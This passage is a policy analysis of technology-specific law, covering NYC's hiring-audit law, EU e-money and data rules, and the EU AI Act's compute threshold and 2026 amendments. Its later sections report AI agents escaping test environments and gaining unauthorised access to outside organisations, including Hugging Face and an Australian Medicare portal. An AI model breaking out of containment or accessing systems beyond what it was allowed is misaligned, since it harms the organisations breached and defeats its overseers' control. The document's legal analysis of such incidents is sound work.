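The evidence so far is stronger against a special right for computer-generated works than for one, at least if the right is automatic and covers all such works. Whether a short, registered right in expensive outputs would be justified is still unclear, because hardly any of the evidence concerns such outputs.

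### What would count as under-production?

The total number of AI-generated works can't show whether a new right is needed, because there may be billions of pictures and still too few carefully tested games or reference works. To justify a right, supporters would need to identify a kind of work that people would pay for and show that companies don't make it because they expect others to copy it. They would also have to show that a head start, contracts, secrecy and ordinary copyright in the human contribution don't solve the problem.

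Company records would be better evidence than opinions. A studio could show the budget for a project it abandoned, how quickly competitors copied its earlier work, and how much revenue it lost each time. One such case proves little, since companies drop projects for many reasons. The evidence would be much more persuasive if this happened across an industry, and more often with AI-generated works than with comparable human ones.

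If Britain repealed section 9(3), researchers could test whether the protection encourages commercial production. AI-generated text and pictures would lose protection, while AI-generated sound recordings and films would keep it. If production of the two groups had been growing at similar rates, and text and pictures then fell behind, the lost protection might be the cause. Researchers would need figures from before the repeal, so the government would have to start collecting them while section 9(3) is still in force.

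The test would have a weakness, because British companies sell abroad. A publisher that earns most of its money in the United States already has no protection there for a purely AI-generated picture, so losing the British right might not change its plans. Even if no effect were found in Britain, a right covering every major market might still have one. If production did fall, the government would still have to compare the value of the works that were not made with what the public gained from being free to copy the rest.

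## Do the lessons apply to regulatory duties as well as to property rights?

Some of the lessons apply to duties, but ignoring a duty can do more harm than leaving a right unused. The public lost very little when chip companies stopped registering layouts, whereas employers who ignore a law on biased hiring software leave the bias in place. The EU's experience with electronic signatures and electronic money suggests that good substitutes and narrow definitions can undermine regulation much as they undermine a right. Weak enforcement is a greater danger for duties, because there is usually no owner with a financial interest in enforcing them.

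### Why the analogy might fail

A chip company decides whether to register a layout and whether to sue a copyist, and legislators hope that this optional property right will encourage it to invest. Regulatory duties, by contrast, are compulsory, and a public agency usually enforces them to prevent harm to others. A critic could therefore fairly object that the history of chip layouts has little to do with safety rules.

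Regulatory duties and property rights are similar in form, since every exclusive right imposes a duty on everyone else. The database right, for example, forbids a stranger to copy a hotel directory. The practical difference is who notices a breach. A publisher loses money when a rival sells its entries, so it has a strong reason to look for copying, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved.

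Suppose a new law could apply to 1,000 companies but only 50 appear in the official records. If the law grants a right, the other 950 carry on as before and the main loss is the legislature's time, but if it requires a safety test, there could be 950 untested products on sale. The true number may be much smaller, because companies can also respond to a duty by withdrawing the product or changing it so that the law no longer covers it. A low count could therefore mean that companies are disobeying the law or avoiding it, or even that the law is working.

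Many technology-specific laws fall between property rights and regulatory duties. Some offer a legal status that companies can ignore, while others impose duties only on companies that choose to enter a particular business.

### Electronic signatures

The EU adopted its Electronic Signatures Directive in December 1999, when people often questioned whether such signatures were legally valid. The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) describes three levels of signature. A simple signature could be a name typed at the end of an email. An advanced signature had to meet stricter requirements, which in practice usually meant public-key encryption, where the signer uses a secret key and others check the result with a public one. A qualified signature also needed a special certificate and a secure device, normally a smart card, but member states had to treat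 it like a handwritten one.

People used qualified signatures much less than the Commission had expected. Most online banks relied on one-time passwords, which belonged to the simplest level of signature. The Commission's main explanation was that banks had paid for systems to serve their own customers and gained little by letting them use those systems elsewhere. Smart cards and readers were also expensive, many certificates worked with only one application, and companies doubted that they could keep signed documents readable for 30 years.

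Database publishers had a similar experience, because contracts and passwords already gave them most of the protection they needed. Disuse did little harm in either case, since nobody had to use a qualified signature and the alternatives worked. The European Commission considered the directive's objectives largely fulfilled because every member state recognised electronic signatures in law, but it acknowledged that there were too few court cases to show how judges treated them.

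In 2014 the EU replaced the directive with a regulation known as eIDAS, most of which has applied since July 2016. eIDAS kept the three levels but applies in every EU country without separate national laws. It also lets a provider keep the signer's key on its own servers, so signers no longer need a smart card. The 1999 directive was nominally neutral about technology, but its security requirements tied the highest level to one expensive way of signing.

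### Electronic money

The E-Money Directive of 2000 was closer to a regulatory duty. It required companies that weren't banks to get a licence to issue electronic money, though the rules were meant to be lighter than those for banks. The directive defined electronic money as value "stored on an electronic device", issued in return for at least the same amount of ordinary money, and accepted by businesses other than the issuer.

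This definition suited the smart cards of the 1990s, which people used instead of coins at parking meters. It was much less clear whether the definition covered services such as PayPal, which kept customers' balances on central servers. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), the EU had nine licensed issuers in 2005 and 20 at the end of 2007, plus 127 small ones that national authorities had excused from some or all of the rules. In mid-2007, about €1 billion of electronic money was in circulation, less than 0.2 per cent of the value of cash.

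The licence was expensive for small companies. An issuer had to hold €1 million in capital or 2 per cent of the electronic money it had issued, whichever was higher. A company with €50 million outstanding therefore needed capital equal to 2 per cent of that amount, but one with €5 million needed 20 per cent. Licensed issuers also couldn't run unrelated businesses, so a mobile phone company would have had to set up a separate firm to issue electronic money.

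Mobile customers were already using prepaid credit to buy games and ringtones from other sellers. Almost every member state in effect exempted these services, for varying reasons, so customers lacked the directive's guarantee that they could get their unspent money back. A French association of voucher companies said that legal uncertainty had stopped its members from issuing electronic vouchers. The association had an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint is plausible. The same unclear definition could leave some customers unprotected and keep other products off the market.

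The chip statute had a similar weakness because it tied protection to "a piece of semiconductor material". But in neither case does the definition fully explain the low take-up. Some people interviewed for the e-money evaluation said that customers started using electronic money only when they practically had to, for example at the many Dutch parking meters that accepted nothing else, and that some then used it for other things. Belgian banks had put an electronic money function on about 10 million cards, but customers actively used only a fifth of them. Those banks didn't need the special licence, so its cost can't explain their customers' lack of interest.

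The directive had a review clause, and the Commission acted on it. In July 2006 it saw a case for a "fundamental overhaul", according to the European Parliament's *Electronic money* (2006). Agence Europe's *Commission wants greater competition in e-money market* (2008) reports that its 2008 proposal included a more neutral definition. The 2009 directive covers electronically stored value wherever the issuer keeps it. It also cut the initial capital requirement to €350,000 and let issuers run other businesses. Most member states still missed the April 2011 deadline for putting it into national law, according to a later Commission report.

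### Data intermediaries and data altruism

The Data Governance Act of 2022 was supposed to make people more willing to share data. It regulates data intermediaries, which connect those who hold data with those who want to use it. A platform that passes farmers' soil measurements to seed companies might be one. An intermediary must notify a public authority, run the service through a separate legal entity, and not use the data for its own purposes.

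The Act also created a voluntary status for non-profit "data altruism" organisations, which collect data that people or companies donate for purposes such as medical research. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes the EU register of these organisations as a seal of trust.

*Data Intermediation Services*, a summary by the analytics vendor SealMetrics, reports that only 27 intermediaries had registered, against the 100 to 150 expected. SealMetrics blames the burden of the rules. The low number could also mean that few companies saw a profitable business in sharing other people's data, or that some had arranged their services to fall outside the definition.

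The European Commission's (2025) proposed Digital Omnibus would make registration voluntary for intermediaries too and drop the requirement for a separate legal entity. Only registered providers could use the official label and logo, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the package weakens public oversight and gives more control to companies that hold data. A Council compromise text was still circulating in June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

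The change would turn a duty into something more like a right. Companies that ignored the label would lose only the label, but their customers would lose the Act's guarantee of neutrality and have to rely on contracts and general law. Whether that matters depends on how often intermediaries would misuse data without the rule, which the number of registrations doesn't measure.

### New York's law on hiring tools

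New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test of the objection because it imposes a plain duty on employers for the benefit of other people. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion.

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

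The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 men and 40 women. Dividing the women's selection rate (0.4) by the men's (0.5) gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.8. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

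Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose that another 25 applicants, all women, didn't state their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, and their ratio would fall to 0.64. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits and found that 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28 per cent if the missing applicants resembled the others.

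### How employers exempt themselves

An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its software doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions. Under the city's rules, software meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

Two banks might buy the same program for scoring CVs. If the first interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores and considers nothing else, it needs an audit. If the second gives equal weight to the score, work experience and a recruiter's opinion, it can conclude that the law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't outweigh either of the other factors. The second bank's recruiters may agree with the program nearly every time, but only the bank can know that. Applicants would see the same online form at both banks.

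The second bank doesn't have to apply for an exemption or tell anyone its reasons. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says the drafters originally planned to cover most such tools and narrowed the law late in the process.

In a dispute over a property right such as the database right, the owner argues for a broad reading of the law, the alleged copier argues for a narrow one, and a judge decides. Employers also have an interest in a narrow reading of Local Law 144, but rejected applicants can't sue under it, so there may be nobody to argue for a broad one.

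### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University, acting as job seekers, searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden a bad result. Eighteen audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered, but 9 per cent if 200 did. The study's title refers to the fact that the absence of a published audit proves neither compliance nor a breach.

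The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. That complies with the law, but it helps applicants only if the recruiters are less biased than the software. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

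Some employers have a good reason to hide an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If the chance of a fine is one in 100, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing a low impact ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. In a related study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

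The published results may therefore make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the *Null Compliance* study were below 0.8. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below that level. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each audit contains many ratios, but the second shows that employers disclose some unfavourable results.

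### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received just two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026).

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

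Better call handling would help, but two complaints would be a poor measure of harm even if every call had gone through. Applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them, and they can't tell whether the employer needed an audit.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Enforcement can improve while the law's definition stays the same, which would help researchers tell which of the two caused more of the problem. If many more audits appear, weak enforcement was probably a large part of it, but if employers still say they are exempt, the definition is more to blame.

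General law also covers some of the harm. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already applies to automated screening. The test is whether the screening measures what the job requires. In 2023 a company whose software had rejected older applicants agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the agency. A Local Law 144 audit wouldn't have caught this, because it doesn't cover age. But Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. So a bespoke duty may be worth having as a backup, provided someone enforces it.

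### Which failures carry over?

The objection is right about the meaning of disuse, but several causes of failure are common to rights and duties.

| Cause of failure | Does it apply to duties? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition tied to a technical method | Yes | Electronic money "stored on an electronic device" |
| Good substitutes | Mainly for optional schemes | One-time passwords |
| No central record of use | Yes | Bias audits scattered across employers' websites |
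| Beneficiaries don't bother to use the law | Not in the same way, since a duty binds the unwilling | – |
| Companies decide whether the law covers them | Much more than to rights | Local Law 144 |
| Enforcer lacks information or motive | More than to rights | Two complaints in two years |

People subject to a compulsory duty can't choose a substitute instead. An employer must publish an audit even though civil rights law already prohibits discrimination, but that law affects whether the city needed a separate one. To judge that need, an evaluator would have to know how much discrimination civil rights law already prevents, which is harder to find out than whether banks prefer one-time passwords.

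Property rights can also be hard to enforce. European plant breeders struggle to collect their fees for saved seed, but they have a reason to keep trying because they lose money when farmers cheat. A city department gains no money from finding a biased hiring tool and has many other laws to enforce. Legislators could give a right to sue to job applicants, who have a stake in the result, but applicants would still need some way to discover that a tool had assessed them.

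Regulators sometimes have to let companies judge whether a law covers them, because no agency can inspect every business first. The EU's AI Act also relies on companies' own judgment for some systems. The particular weakness of Local Law 144 is that an employer can exempt itself without leaving any record for an inspector to check.

One advantage of duties over property rights is that a legislature can usually change a duty without taking anything from an owner. The EU replaced its e-money rules after nine years and proposed to loosen the Data Governance Act after three, whereas the database right has lasted thirty. Companies that have paid to comply, and the auditors they hire, may still oppose a change, but they have a much weaker claim to compensation than a publisher whose right has ten years left.

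## How does the EU AI Act cope with technology its drafters did not foresee?

The EU AI Act copes with unforeseen technology mainly by letting officials adjust parts of it without a new law. When general-purpose models became prominent during the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on them and let the European Commission change its main numerical threshold. That threshold is a poor guide to models that gain much of their ability after training, but the Commission had not changed it by September 2026. The Act's longest delays affect its older rules on high-risk uses. Those rules were delayed because the necessary standards and authorities weren't ready, which had little to do with unforeseen technology.

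### Duties by use and duties by model

The AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has two layers of duties. The first depends on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks and keep technical documentation, whichever kind of AI the software uses. Such rules should hold up fairly well as technology changes, because they apply to uses, such as hiring, that continue when the software changes.

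The second layer covers general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. The same model might write code, translate contracts and screen job applications, so nobody can assign it to one use in advance. Providers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. Systemic risks include loss of human control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

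The first draft of the AI Act became outdated before it was law, but the slow procedure gave legislators time to revise it. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation. By then, national governments had drafted a few provisions on general-purpose systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on "foundation models", its name for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy argued that autumn for self-regulation instead. Negotiators agreed on a binding chapter in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

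### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Legislators chose the amount of arithmetic used in training to identify the models that should carry the extra duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the number of operations used to train a model. One is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of the guidelines' examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or about 10²³ operations. Reaching the threshold on the same chips would take more than 18 million chip-hours.

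For many language models there is a simpler estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the same tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴, well below it.

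The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. A 400-billion-parameter model that used 30 billion for each token would need about as much computation as the smaller model, and would also fall below the threshold.

Companies make these estimates themselves, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A company could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators have no independent technical way to check that such reports are accurate or that companies have disclosed every training run.

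A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Large training runs take months of planning, so the notice may be due before training is complete. The company can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by promising good safeguards.

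### Computation that doesn't count

The threshold counts the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it, known as inference. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates roughly that ten times more inference computation improves performance about as much as five times more training computation.

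By that rule, the 30-billion-parameter model would perform like a model at the threshold if it used about 6.5 times its usual computation to answer. The studies behind the rule are consistent with any multiple from about 4 to 14. Extra computation helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods also stop improving beyond a certain point.

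Ord considered adding this computation to the threshold but saw a serious problem. The current rule applies to the model itself, whereas the revised rule would depend on how each customer used it. The same model would stay below the threshold when a student asked for a quick answer but might exceed it when a company ran it for hours on one problem.

The guidelines deal more fully with models that learn from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model. But if the larger model generates private training data for the smaller one, the developer must count the computation used to generate this synthetic data, including data it later discarded.

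The next table applies these rules to the two example models. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the larger model isn't being trained.

| Model | Operations that count | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 30 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The smaller model, if the larger one writes 10 trillion private tokens and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion among the 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ + 8.0 × 10²⁴ = 1.07 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
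| The same, if the synthetic data are publicly accessible | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No |

The last two models would be identical, with the same abilities and risks. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This is a sensible practical reason, but the exclusion apparently lets a developer bring a model back under the threshold by publishing the synthetic data.

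A company that modifies somebody else's model faces a separate threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the 400-billion-parameter model. This threshold spares thousands of small companies needless paperwork, but a modification using far less computation could remove a model's safeguards.

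### Is the threshold still useful?

Training computation combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which a company can estimate before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities are closer to what legislators care about, but a company can't run them until the model exists. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for ability but still considers it the most suitable starting point.

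The threshold also excludes most of the industry. *Open source and AI*, by the consultancy inno3, estimates that about a dozen suppliers worldwide, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A test based on every model's abilities would require many more companies to prove their models harmless.

More recent research is less favourable to thresholds. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that models increasingly gain abilities after training, through longer reasoning and software that lets them use tools and remember earlier work. Developers can also compress capable models to run on ordinary computers. None of the EU, US and British threshold rules he examined imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs. He concludes that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't regulate what happens after training.

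That conclusion is convincing, and it doesn't require abandoning the threshold. The threshold can work as a crude first filter if officials find the dangerous models it misses and exempt the harmless ones it catches. So far, it seems to identify the right companies, since the best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is harder to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, with periodic reviews, which would release the 400-billion-parameter model from the extra duties. Ord suggests that a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, could apply to models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Both proposals are reasonable. Ordinary models need more computation each year to reach the frontier, while reasoning models can get there with less training, so a single threshold can't follow both trends.

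### What officials can change

The AI Act gives officials several ways to respond when new technology makes a definition outdated. Under the American chip statute, only Congress can amend such a definition, and only courts can authoritatively reinterpret it.

| Tool | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, a decision that amends details of the law | The 10²⁵ threshold, other measures of ability, and some entries on the list of high-risk uses | Parliament or national governments can block it |
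| Designation | The status of one model below the threshold | The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months |
| Guidelines | The Commission's own interpretation | Courts can disagree |
| Code of practice | Recommended ways for model providers to comply | Voluntary |
| Harmonised standards | Technical methods that create a presumption of compliance | Separate standards bodies must write them |
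| Reviews under Article 112 | Nothing directly | Legislators must act on the findings |

Delegated acts are the most important of these for the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but sets no formula or date for doing so. Parliament and the national governments have three months to object to a change, or six if they ask for more time. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

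Designation deals better with the problem of inference, because it can reach a model trained with very little computation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which it appointed in June 2026. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission explains that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The 30-billion-parameter model could therefore come under the strictest rules if it turned out to be an exceptionally capable agent. Somebody would have to notice it first, because its provider would have no duty to report that it had crossed a threshold.

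Guidelines can change even faster. In April 2025, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² operations for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). After a consultation, it raised the threshold to 10²³ in July because several of the smaller models it had used as examples were academic research projects. The threshold is only indicative. A model that used 10²⁴ operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10²³ may be. This definition is more durable than the one for chips because it depends more on what a model can do than on the number of operations.

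Article 112 also sets a timetable for considering larger changes to the Act. The Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. Broader evaluations are due by August 2028 and August 2029, and then every four years.

The drawback of this flexibility is that companies have to follow the views of an authority that may later investigate them, because the Commission writes the guidelines, can move the threshold and enforces the rules. Parliament can block a delegated act but not guidelines. Some parts of the Act are also as rigid as any ordinary statute. The Commission can't use a delegated act to ban a new practice, postpone a deadline or rewrite the exemption for research. In 2026 legislators had to ban a new practice and postpone a deadline themselves.

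### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of a simplification package. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for many high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards, the national authorities that would supervise companies and the arrangements for checking products were all late. They also conceded that complying had turned out to be a heavier burden than expected.

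A system already on the market before the new date doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without complying. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to do this. Products launched during the 16-month delay may therefore never have to comply, although AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

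Other changes loosened the rules. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements into the law on machine safety. Small and medium-sized companies got simpler paperwork.

Legislators also tightened the Act. Its 2024 list of banned practices did not include "nudification" apps, but from 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks this rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and it hasn't installed reasonable safeguards.

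The EU also kept a safeguard that New York's law on hiring tools lacks. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed field such as employment. It must then record its reasons, which the authorities can demand to see, and register the system in an EU database. The new law shortened the registration form but kept the requirement, so inspectors will at least have a list of companies that exempted themselves.

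Little of this affected the chapter on general-purpose models, whose duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw one, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

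The Commission's AI Office does this work with a small staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But they have only a few frontier companies to watch and can require answers from them, whereas New York's city department relied mainly on complaints.

### When a model leaves its test environment

The first major dispute concerns something the drafters apparently didn't plan for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

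OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

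The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests.

The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials, in which a company tries out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The models attacked real organisations, but they did so after escaping by accident, which doesn't fit this description well.

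For its part, the Commission has a good argument that the Act's duties apply before a model is released. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Under the guidelines, that life begins with the main training run and includes all the provider's later work on the model, before and after release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, the guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which may find that they read the Act too broadly.

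The outcome may depend on whether the provider was already selling each model. If so, the provider owed the safety duties anyway, and testing the model would be a weak excuse for ignoring them. The case for the exemption looks much stronger if the model was unreleased and existed only for experiments.

The hardest case is an unreleased model that the company's own engineers use for daily work. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the Act applies to such internal use unless the company developed and used the model solely for scientific research, but acknowledges that the question is open. The answer matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

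The exemption can also be too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may come under the Act when they publish models alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The drafters made the exemption depend on publication, so a university group that shares a harmless model may be more exposed to the Act than a company that keeps a dangerous one private.

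General law covers part of the gap. The organisations that the models hacked may be able to sue for damages, whether or not the AI Act applies. But criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove if an agent broke out against its developer's wishes. Lawsuits also come only after the damage, whereas the Act's safety duties are meant to prevent it.

If the Court of Justice sides with the companies, the Commission won't be able to close the gap by itself. Legislators would have to amend the exemption. They left it unchanged in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which they signed in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure.

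### Healthy correction or premature law?

Supporters of the 2026 changes can call them the kind of maintenance the chip statute never received. Legislators saw that the standards were late and moved the deadline before companies had to comply without them. Danish Standards explains the postponement this way in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, though as a standards body it has an interest in the view that standards should come first. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the changes for a broad pause. The amendment process took about eight months, while the EU took nine years to replace its outdated rules on electronic money.

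Critics can reply that a law shouldn't need amending six days before its main duties begin. In 2024 legislators set deadlines that depended on standards nobody had written. Companies that prepared early spent money on requirements that then changed, and job applicants will wait longer for protection. Legislators also relaxed several duties before seeing how they worked, so they can't have learned from the results. The EU didn't have to move first. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators elsewhere chose non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations.

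The critics are right about the timetable. The drafters underestimated how long it would take to turn general requirements into technical standards and to set up authorities in 27 countries. The delay doesn't show that AI changed too fast for the law, because software for ranking job applicants existed in 2021 and the drafters understood it reasonably well. The delay also isn't good evidence against the high-risk duties themselves, because hardly any company has yet had to follow them.

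The chapter on general-purpose models is evidence against the idea that the EU should have waited. Negotiators wrote it quickly for a technology that the first draft had missed, yet its duties applied on time. Without it, the Commission would have had no powers under the Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. Whether those powers cover the tests themselves is still disputed. The high-risk rules now have a new deadline of December 2027. If legislators postpone them again because the standards still aren't ready, it will be much harder to call the first delay a healthy correction.

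## How should a new AI-specific rule be designed and reviewed?

Before writing a new AI rule, a legislature should show what existing law misses and record how often the problem occurs. The rule should define the harm or function it covers, fit with other laws, name an enforcer and require data on its use. It should also state what happens if a later review finds no benefit. When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, legislators can't wait for all this evidence, but they can start with a duty that costs little to comply with and helps produce that evidence.

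A duty to report serious AI incidents is a good test of this approach, because governments and victims have recently learned of several incidents weeks or months late.

### The late notice in Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

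The damage was small. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the agent obtained no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called what it did obtain "not particularly sensitive". But Services Australia confirmed in mid-September that the portal had a security flaw. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least four weeks while the government didn't, and anyone else who found it could have used it too.

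PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the notice inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. In November the government announced compulsory breach reporting and independent checks of advanced models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). It also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

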